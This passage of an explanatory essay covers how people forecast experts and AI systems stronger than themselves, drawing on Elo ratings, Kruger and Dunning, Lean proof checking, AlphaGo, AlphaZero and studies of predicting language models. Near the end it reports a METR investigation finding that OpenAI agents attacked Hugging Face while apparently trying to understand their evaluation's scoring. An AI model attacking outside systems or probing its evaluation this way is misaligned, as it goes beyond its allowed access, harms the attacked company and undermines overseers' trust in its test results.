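A 200-point lead gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. An 800-point lead gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or 0.99.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
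| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

*Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess* explains that under an older version of the rating system, a player with a 200-point lead was expected to score 75%, a figure the logistic formula approximates. The forecast depends only on the difference between ratings, so it is the same when a player rated 1900 faces one rated 1100 as when a player rated 2700 faces one rated 1900. An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

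Someone who has never played chess can use this formula. If one player is rated 800 points higher and there are no draws, predicting that this player will win would be right 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The skill score is therefore (99 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.98. For single moves, the 1900 model's best match rate gives a skill score of about 0.50 against blind guessing. When the players have equal ratings, the formula predicts the result no better than a coin toss, but a chess model could still predict about half of the moves.

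The ratings come from earlier games, so the forecaster is relying on a long record of results. Few other fields have records as good. The historian might find out how many of the firm's repaired houses cracked again, but if the firm accepts only easy cases, its record will overstate the engineers' skill. For a new kind of problem, there may be no record at all.

The expert also has to be good enough for the task, as well as better than other people. Kasparov would almost certainly beat a beginner, but not if he started with only a king. An excellent engineer may be unable to save a house on a collapsing cliff.

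### When the goal is wrong or incomplete

The forecast can also fail because the forecaster is wrong about the expert's goal. A grandmaster playing his six-year-old daughter may be trying to lose without her noticing. His skill then makes the usual forecast worse, since he is better than most people at disguising deliberate mistakes. If the engineer mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit, she may recommend underpinning a house that needs only filler. A historian who assumed that she was trying to save her client money would then be wrong about both the repair and its cost.

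People sometimes infer an expert's goal from past results. Arbital suggests that if an agent's past actions led to similar results, we might infer that it wanted those results and expect more of them. But different goals can produce the same record. An engineer who wants sound houses and one who wants good reviews may behave identically until a client doesn't want to hear about a problem with the drains.

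A forecaster who correctly identifies an expert's goal still learns little about what else will happen on the way. Yampolskiy points out that there are countless routes to any result, and claims that most of them have harmful side effects. He doesn't support that claim with a count, and an expert who cares about those effects will avoid many of the harmful routes. But a forecaster who knows only that the friend wants to reach the airport can't rule out a speeding fine. And a householder might correctly predict that the engineer would keep the walls standing, but not that the ash tree would be removed.

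## Can novices recognise a good solution when they see it?

A householder who didn't predict that the engineer would want to remove the ash tree still has to decide whether to let her. If he can see that it's a good idea once she suggests it, it matters little that he didn't predict it. Otherwise, he needs some other reason to trust her.

### Finding an answer and checking it

The number 8633 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Someone who looks for them by trying the prime numbers in order will do 23 divisions that leave a remainder before reaching 89, which goes in exactly 97 times. Checking that answer takes only one multiplication, 89 × 97 = 8633.

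A mathematician might factor 8633 much faster than a novice. She notices that 8633 is 93² − 4². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b) × (a + b), the answer is (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), or 89 × 97. A novice who has never seen this trick is unlikely to predict that she will start by squaring 93, but he can check her answer as well as she can.

Some answers about factors are harder to check. If the expert says that 8629 has no factors except 1 and itself, the novice has nothing to multiply, and the only method he knows would take 24 divisions.

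A safe's combination, like the factors of 8633, is easier to check than to find. Finding it may take thousands of attempts, but anyone can quickly test a combination by pulling the handle, even without the knowledge used to find it.

A patient may be unable to tell from his own outcome whether his doctor chose the better plan. Suppose 90% of patients are well ten years after starting one plan and 80% are well ten years after starting another, and a patient thinks his doctor was equally likely to have chosen either. If he is well after ten years, the probability that he was on the better plan rises only from 50% to 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). A researcher would need about 200 patients on each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The patient has to choose long before these outcomes are known, and he never finds out how he would have done on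 the other plan.

Anyone can check a short mathematical proof line by line, but a proof at the edge of research may depend on knowledge that few people have. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which reports a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, describes correctness as "hard to establish without expert review".

### Marking other people's answers

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested whether people who are bad at something can recognise when others are good at it. In their third study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test, then estimated how many questions they had got right and what percentage of their classmates they had beaten. Four to six weeks later, the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters came back and marked five classmates' tests, estimating how many answers were right on each.

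| | Lowest quarter (17 students) | Highest quarter (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions they got right | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Questions they thought they got right | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Actual percentile | 10th | 89th |
| Percentile they estimated | 61st | 70th |
| Correlation between their marks and the true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Total error over the five tests they marked | 17.4 | 9.2 |

The marks low scorers gave were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for high scorers. The low scorers could still tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, since a correlation of 0.37 is well above zero.

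The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. They knew that the five tests they had marked reflected the range of scores in the class. The high scorers realised that most of their classmates had done worse than expected, and raised their estimates of their own percentile. The low scorers had just read tests with, on average, about four more correct answers than their own, but they didn't lower their estimates and, if anything, raised them slightly.

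Kruger and Dunning conclude that the low scorers couldn't learn from better answers because they didn't recognise them as better. The low scorers may also have been reluctant to think badly of themselves. The marks they gave contained some information about who had done well, but they don't seem to have used it.

A fourth study tested whether training would help. Another 140 students solved ten logic problems by choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Half of them, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes on a training packet, and everyone judged which of their own answers were right. The lowest quarter had solved 0.3 problems on average. Within that quarter, students without training correctly judged 3.5 of their ten answers on average, because they thought many of their wrong answers were right. Those with training correctly judged 9.3.

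So people can quickly learn to recognise a good solution, at least when all the problems depend on the same kind of reasoning. But the packet taught these students how to solve the problems, so the study can't show whether they could have learned to recognise good solutions without learning to produce them.

Kruger and Dunning expect the ability to produce a good solution and the ability to recognise one to go together in fields such as grammar, where knowing the rules is most of the skill. They point out that a basketball coach, by contrast, may understand the game very well but be unable to dunk. They also say that people overestimate themselves only if they know enough to think they have an answer. Few people, for example, think they can translate Slovenian proverbs. A historian is more likely to overestimate his ability to repair a cracked wall, because he has seen people fill cracks.

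### Which statistical criticisms apply

The best-known claim from this research is that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most, known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Critics argue that much of the effect comes from how researchers measure it. In a test described in Fortune (2023), the lowest-scoring quarter of students thought they had beaten 62% of test-takers, while the highest-scoring quarter thought they had beaten 68%. According to the article, comparing these guesses with students' actual percentiles greatly exaggerates the low scorers' error.

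If every student guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the lowest quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the highest quarter, whose true average is 87.5, would underestimate themselves by 22.5. Low scorers would look much less self-aware, even though everyone made the same guess. Dunning's later chapter, *Dunning Kruger Effect*, lists this kind of explanation as "noise plus bias", in which people's guesses barely follow their scores and most people think they are above average.

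A related criticism is that a single test score partly reflects luck. The lowest quarter will include some students who had a bad day and judged their own ability more accurately than their scores suggest. Kruger and Dunning reply that luck can't explain why training changed the low scorers' self-ratings, or why the lowest quarter's errors in judging themselves were nearly four times as large as the highest quarter's. The training result is the stronger evidence, because a general tendency to feel above average could also produce unequal errors.

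Neither criticism weakens the marking results much. The students estimated how many questions a classmate had got right, so the results don't depend on percentiles. Luck would have put some able students in the lowest quarter and some weaker ones in the highest, which would normally make the two groups' marking look more alike.

The criticisms do affect the self-ratings, which were percentiles, so the size of the low scorers' overestimate is doubtful. Their failure to lower it after seeing better tests is a separate finding, but it comes from 17 people, and no comparison group re-rated themselves without marking tests. In the fourth study, however, untrained students in both the lowest and highest quarters gave about the same percentiles as before when asked again, so the high scorers who marked tests probably raised their ratings because of what they had read.

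### Why the best answers can look wrong

A student who marks tests by comparing them with his own answers will be especially bad at recognising someone better than him. Suppose he is sure of all 20 of his answers, but eight are wrong. He gives a perfect test 12 marks, because its answers differ from his on those eight questions. He gives full marks to a test that repeats all his answers, including the mistakes. But he can mark a very weak test accurately. If a classmate got only four questions right, and the student also got those four right and shares none of the classmate's mistakes, he correctly gives the test four marks.

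*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) reviews research on this problem, which Dunning calls the "flawed evaluator". He argues that most people fail to recognise genius in others and superior ideas because of gaps in their own knowledge. He adds that organisations have trouble identifying their best people and advice, and that a vote can mislead when too few group members can see which idea is best. Dunning describes the review as selective, and it concentrates on work that builds on his own earlier findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

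The student would do better if he knew which of his answers were guesses. He could then treat a disagreement on those questions as a reason to doubt himself. The historian can likewise doubt himself when he disagrees with the engineer, because he knows he has never studied walls.

### The air conditioner in the 11th century

Sometimes a novice has no answer of their own to compare with the expert's. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. If a visitor suggested running cold river water over the surfaces inside, the householder would understand why it could work, even if he might not have thought of it himself. If the visitor showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, he wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool anything.

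In an air conditioner, a fluid evaporates in a coil inside the house and takes heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, making it hot enough to release heat outdoors and turn back into liquid. The householder may know that a wet cloth feels cold as it dries, but he doesn't know that pressure changes a fluid's boiling point. Without that fact, he can't tell from the sketch how the pipe and compressor would cool the house.

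The householder didn't think of using river water, just as people in the studies of act generation left options out of their lists. A list of possible solutions would have helped him there, but it wouldn't have helped with the air conditioner, which he couldn't assess even when shown the design. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that people who don't know all the rules of a domain can't easily set a limit on what someone else might achieve in it. The householder might, for instance, be wrongly certain that nothing could make his room colder than the river.

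In Yudkowsky's example, the visitor neither explains the air conditioner nor turns it on. If he turned it on, the householder would feel cold air within minutes and could check the result without understanding the machine. An explanation might also work, but the householder would have to take the facts about pressure on trust, and a swindler could explain a sketch of a useless machine just as convincingly.

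Most cases are less extreme, because few experts know nine centuries' worth of facts that their clients don't. One sentence of explanation is enough for the historian to understand why the crack gauge is useful. He would find it harder to judge whether to cut down the ash tree, because clay that has been dry for years can swell when the tree is gone and lift the house. If he hears only that the roots are drying the soil, he might readily agree to cut it down, so he may approve a bad plan as easily as a good one.

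### How hindsight hides the failure to predict

People who have heard a good explanation may find it hard to remember how the problem looked before. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told some of them that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, and told the others nothing about how the war ended. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

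People thought an outcome had been more likely if Fischhoff told them it had happened, even when it hadn't. Being told the outcome also changed which facts in the passage they read seemed important to them. In further experiments, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as others who didn't know it would. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

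This is close to the curse of knowledge, except that people can also misjudge what they themselves used to think. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened.

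In the same way, the historian may remember giving the engineer's actual first step a probability of 30% when he gave it 5%. He would then calculate his logarithmic penalty as 1.20 instead of 3.00. Because 1.20 is lower than the 1.39 penalty for an even spread over four options, he would wrongly conclude that he had some idea of how engineers work, and he would see little reason to study them before his next prediction.

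Hindsight can spoil a test of recognition too. If a researcher shows novices the engineer's plan, tells them it worked, and asks whether they would have chosen it, many will say yes. In a fair test, the researcher would mix the engineer's plan with others that sound equally reasonable, and reveal which was hers only after the novices had chosen.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

If the historian can't judge the plans, he may be able to judge the people who made them. Suppose one engineer wants to underpin the house and another wants to monitor the crack for a year. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, considers five kinds of evidence that a layperson like the historian could use to decide which expert to trust.

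The historian could listen to the two engineers argue. Even if he can't follow the technical points, he may notice that one of them answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman calls this indirect evidence because it concerns how well the engineers argue, and the historian still can't judge the claims themselves. But a quick and confident speaker may simply be good at debating.

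Asking more engineers would show which side has more support, but their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose the two plans seem equally likely to be right at first, and each engineer is right 80% of the time. One engineer who favours monitoring makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is the right plan. A second engineer who independently agrees raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second always repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many such followers the historian asks.

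Qualifications and membership of professional bodies provide a third kind of evidence, since they show what other experts think of an engineer. But the historian has to trust the people who award them. He can also look for conflicts of interest, such as a share in an underpinning firm. These are a reason for caution, though a biased engineer may still be right. A whole profession can also share a bias, which comparing its members would not reveal.

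Goldman thinks that an expert's past results may be the best evidence available to a layperson. Someone who can't judge an expert's claims can sometimes still judge her record. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't calculate when an eclipse will occur, but on the predicted day he can look at the sky and see whether the astronomer was right. People can therefore use the claims that become easy to check to decide which experts to trust on the rest.

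That last step assumes that success on one kind of problem carries over to another. An engineer may be excellent at diagnosing leaking drains, where a repair soon shows whether she was right, but poor at predicting how clay will move over thirty years. The historian would need to know how similar the two problems are, and judging that takes engineering knowledge.

### Proofs that a computer can check

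In mathematics, a computer can check some solutions that no person could assess unaided. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out every step of a proof. A small part of the software, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the definitions and a few basic axioms, regardless of how anyone thought of the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They came from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. About 42% of the main results had a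 Lean version.

The rest needed human readers, and some contained mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had a Lean version, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts.

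Later that month, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which researchers had long assumed to be true. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, much faster than in exponential time in the worst case. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the result verified in Lean is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis. Two computer scientists who first proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review.

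Some proofs are too long for people to check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, that he had found with the company's model Claude. He supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and said it had "full confidence" in the proof. This check gives even people who could not have predicted any of the proof good reason to believe the result.

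### What the checker leaves unverified

Lean checks the formal statement it receives, which may not be the one people have in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove that all numbers of a certain kind have some property, but defines the kind so badly that no number fits. The theorem is then true only because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. Xena warns that AI-generated Lean code needs testing before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet systematically tested the code in OpenAI's October release.

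The Lean proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The task is to show that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false argument that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof of the theorem, but the argument they had asked the chatbot to translate was still wrong.

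Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. At one point, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the paper, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two separate proofs.

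The checker can also have bugs. Xena mentions a past bug in Lean's soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. Mathematicians can run the same proof through more than one version of the checker, each written in a different programming language, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

A valid proof may also have been published already, and checking the proof won't reveal that. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the owner of a website listing the problems had missed.

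Lean also cannot identify which results deserve mathematicians' attention. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts close to his speciality and thought only seven were relevant. Just one had a Lean proof. Even an important result may teach people little at first. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have struggled to understand it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

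## Forecasting AI systems that outperform the forecaster

The mathematicians who struggled to follow the AI-written Navier–Stokes proof may have expected its approach, since a mathematician can expect a long calculation and still get lost in it. To measure how predictable such systems are, researchers have to collect forecasts beforehand and compare them with what the systems do.

AI systems are hard to predict for some of the same reasons as human experts. A forecaster can't predict a step he has never thought of, and Vinge's principle rules out perfect prediction of a stronger chess program just as it does of a stronger human player. But the historian struggles to predict the engineer mainly because she has learned things he hasn't. A language model may have learned from every book he has read and from her manuals too, so he might expect it to be a better version of himself that makes mistakes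 only where he would be unsure.

Forecasters who expect an AI system to fail on the questions they find hardest can be wrong. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that in a Japanese quiz competition, systems built on language models answered more than 90% of questions correctly, far more than people did. Yet on a question that 67% of people got right, OpenAI's GPT-4o often answered "torch" instead of "lantern".

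People and models also make some of the same mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both filled gaps in short descriptions of everyday events. Both could complete a description in which some soup gets warmer, but they often failed to say that soup standing on a table gets colder. A forecaster who makes the same mistake may correctly predict the model's answer but be wrong about the outcome, because he will expect that answer to be right.

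*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026) sorts the mistakes that people and models made on 56 reasoning tasks. The models' mistakes fell into much the same categories as people's. Order effects, in which the sequence of the material changes the answers, were weaker and less consistent in the models. But the comparison includes only tasks on which both people and models made at least one mistake, so it leaves out tasks that only the models got wrong, which are the most likely to surprise a human forecaster.

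### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, said he had never seen a human play it, then decided it was beautiful.

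The move turned out to be very good. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives it as a prominent example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked.

There were 36 stones on the board before the move, which left about 325 empty points. Someone who knew nothing about Go and spread probability evenly over those points would have given the move played about 0.3%, for a logarithmic penalty of 5.8. A commentator who considered the move a mistake had probably given it less than that, and so would have scored worse on this move than the person who knew nothing. The commentator would have scored far better on most other moves by knowing which few points were worth considering.

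Move 37 is famous because it was unusual, so we can't use it to estimate how often experts failed to predict AlphaGo's moves. Scientific American quotes an observer of the program's earlier games against Fan Hui who couldn't tell from the moves which player was the computer.

AlphaGo could also fail to anticipate its opponent. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Lee's move 78 in the fourth game impressed the commentators and led the program to make a mistake on its next move, and it lost the game. AlphaGo had won the first three games, so the weaker player in the match had surprised the stronger one.

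### What professionals learned from stronger programs

A surprising move becomes less surprising once players have studied it. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of learning in 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*). They used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. They also found the move at which each game's sequence first differed from every earlier game in their records.

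Professional Go players' moves had improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. After strong Go programs appeared in 2016 and 2017, the players made much better moves and departed from previous games at an earlier move.

New moves improved the most. Before the programs appeared, the first new move of a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality scale, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left new moves about 0.1 points worse.

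Memorising the programs' moves can't easily explain all of the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still improved, though this test doesn't rule out players copying a program's second choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point almost every game had reached a position that nobody had seen before. So did the moves that players made just after their opponent had departed from KataGo's choices. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so something else that changed in those years may have contributed.

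These players weren't trying to predict KataGo, but their moves matched its first choice about 40% of the time, averaged over seven decades, in the first 60 moves of the game, which were all the researchers studied. A professional who predicted KataGo's moves by asking what he would play himself would be right at roughly that rate. This is high for a game with hundreds of legal moves, but he would still fail to predict more than half of the program's choices.

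### Teaching grandmasters a program's ideas

Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't already have, and tested whether top players could learn them. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network came to represent many concepts that people use.

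Before AlphaZero moves, it examines many possible continuations. The researchers compared the numbers inside its network along the continuation it preferred with the numbers along worse ones. They looked for a pattern v that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred continuation:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers at the same step of the better and worse continuations, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Among the patterns that satisfied this condition, they chose one that used as few of the numbers as possible. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

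The researchers then tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that showed it. They kept a concept only if the weaker version could apply it in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They next studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

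| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. An ordinary calculation from their counts gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02), but it is much less certain than the reported standard error implies.

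It is also unclear whether the grandmasters understood the particular concepts or only learned to look for strange moves because these puzzles had strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think that players at this level already look for such moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games before the final puzzles would have helped settle the question. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions about one concept than from random ones.

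In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop past e3 to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can therefore give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Someone who forecast that the bishop would soon be on e3 would have been right, but would have got the next move wrong and missed the reason for it.

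This experiment measured how often the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move themselves. They might have predicted it more often than they played it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that in the final puzzles the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. A grandmaster who thought AlphaZero had a 40% chance of playing the move, but preferred a different one, would have forecast AlphaZero fairly well and received no credit under the experiment's scoring.

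### How well people predict language models

People who use a language model have to decide which questions to trust it with. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on another. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

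For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they seemed to treat related subjects as related abilities, which sometimes misled them. The model Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a sum that used only small whole numbers. It also kept track of which positions three footballers were playing, but failed a very similar question about the same players.

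To compare models, the researchers scored people's expectations in a way that could count mistakes more heavily:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

b is the person's estimate of the probability that the model will be right, and y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally. With α = 99, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much, which suits someone who would use the model only if at least 99% sure it was right. The table shows average scores, rescaled from 0 to 1.

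| Model | Right and wrong answers count equally | Wrong answers count 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models in the study, ranked first when right and wrong answers counted equally and last when mistakes were penalized very heavily. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people see a capable model succeed and become too confident about what else it can do. But the differences in the right-hand column are tiny and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers also estimated people's beliefs with a statistical model they trained on the survey, so nobody directly forecast GPT-4's answers. The models and their scores are now far out of date.

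People may be overconfident in this way because they think of ability as one thing. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. A program can win quizzes and still confuse a lantern with a torch, so this assumption is a poor one for such a program, though it is reasonable for people who have passed the same exams.

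People also expect models to choose as people do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared people's average choices in a set of decision problems with the average choices GPT-4o made on a person's behalf and the average choices people predicted it would make. The predictions were substantially closer to the human choices than to GPT-4o's. For instance, if people chose 40 on average and GPT-4o chose 80, the average prediction might have been 50.

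A model can explain its answers, which might help people predict the next one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked how GPT-4 would answer a variation on the question. For example, one variation on "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" asks about a sports car. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own, which makes this one of the few direct tests of prediction.

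The test used 50 questions, each with seven variations. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately in the second phase, when they could also read its explanation, but practice may account for some of the gain. Another useful comparison would be with someone who always expects GPT-4 to repeat its first answer, since many variations leave the right answer unchanged.

Two language models that attempted the same task also gained from the explanations, and the weaker model gained about twice as much as the stronger one. But the models first had to decide whether they could infer GPT-4's next answer, so some of their gain may have come from attempting more predictions.

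A teacher can tell people where a model usually fails instead of giving explanations. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that such lessons improved predictions on some subjects, including questions about global facts, but made them worse on four others. Participants had learned that the model tended to do well on sociology and similar topics, and some seem to have applied this to questions about moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail 16 of those questions before the lesson and only three afterwards.

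The lesson had the opposite effect on forecasts for machine learning and statistics. Participants knew that the model struggled with calculation, so they became more pessimistic about any subject that sounded mathematical. They applied a correct rule about the model to the wrong questions, much as a student may know that physicists use conservation of energy but not recognise a problem that calls for it.

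### Testing a system before predicting it

The historian can describe the same house to an AI model in 50 separate conversations and count what it recommends. He can't do this with the engineer, who would remember the earlier visits. If the model suggests a crack gauge in 35 of the conversations, he can forecast a 70% chance that it will suggest one next time, even if he doesn't understand why. He needs to use the same version of the model with the same instructions, and a company may replace that version within months.

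Repeated tests work less well for rare actions. If a model has probability p of taking some harmful step in each run, the chance of never seeing that step in 1,000 independent test runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 1,000 runs without the step can't confidently rule out any rate below that. If people run the model a million times, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 harmful steps.

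The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. A tester who describes only houses with leaking drains will learn little about how the model handles a house on clay. Varying the descriptions helps, but he will vary the details he thinks might matter, and he may leave out the ash tree.

Consulting several models may add less information than consulting several engineers. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, particular errors were remarkably consistent across language models. A forecaster might therefore predict one model's answers quite well, including its mistakes, by asking a second model what the first would say. But agreement between the two models would be weak evidence that the first was right.

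Developers can also record everything a system does, whereas an engineer leaves only her notes and whatever an observer happened to see. The system's records show what it did but not always why, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what determined its answer, as Hong and Roth point out. Investigators can still learn a lot from these records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scoring worked. The attack surprised one of the investigators (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*), so reconstructing a motive afterwards doesn't mean a specialist would have predicted the attack.

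### Are results easier to predict than actions?

Chess ratings predict the winner of a lopsided game almost perfectly, while the best models of human play predict only a little over half of individual moves. But ratings are calculated from earlier games, and a new AI system may have played almost none.

Many experts misjudged the result of AlphaGo's match with Lee before they had seen any of the program's surprising moves. WGBH reports that they had thought Go was too complex for a program to have mastered yet, but AlphaGo won 4–1. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says that the win came "a decade earlier than many predicted".

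They could also misjudge the result during a game. Near the end of the first game, Michael Redmond, a commentator who held the highest professional rank, said that it was still "very close". According to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, was shaking his head because he knew that AlphaGo was winning. Lee soon resigned. Hassabis wasn't a better Go player than Redmond, so his confidence presumably came from information the program provided.

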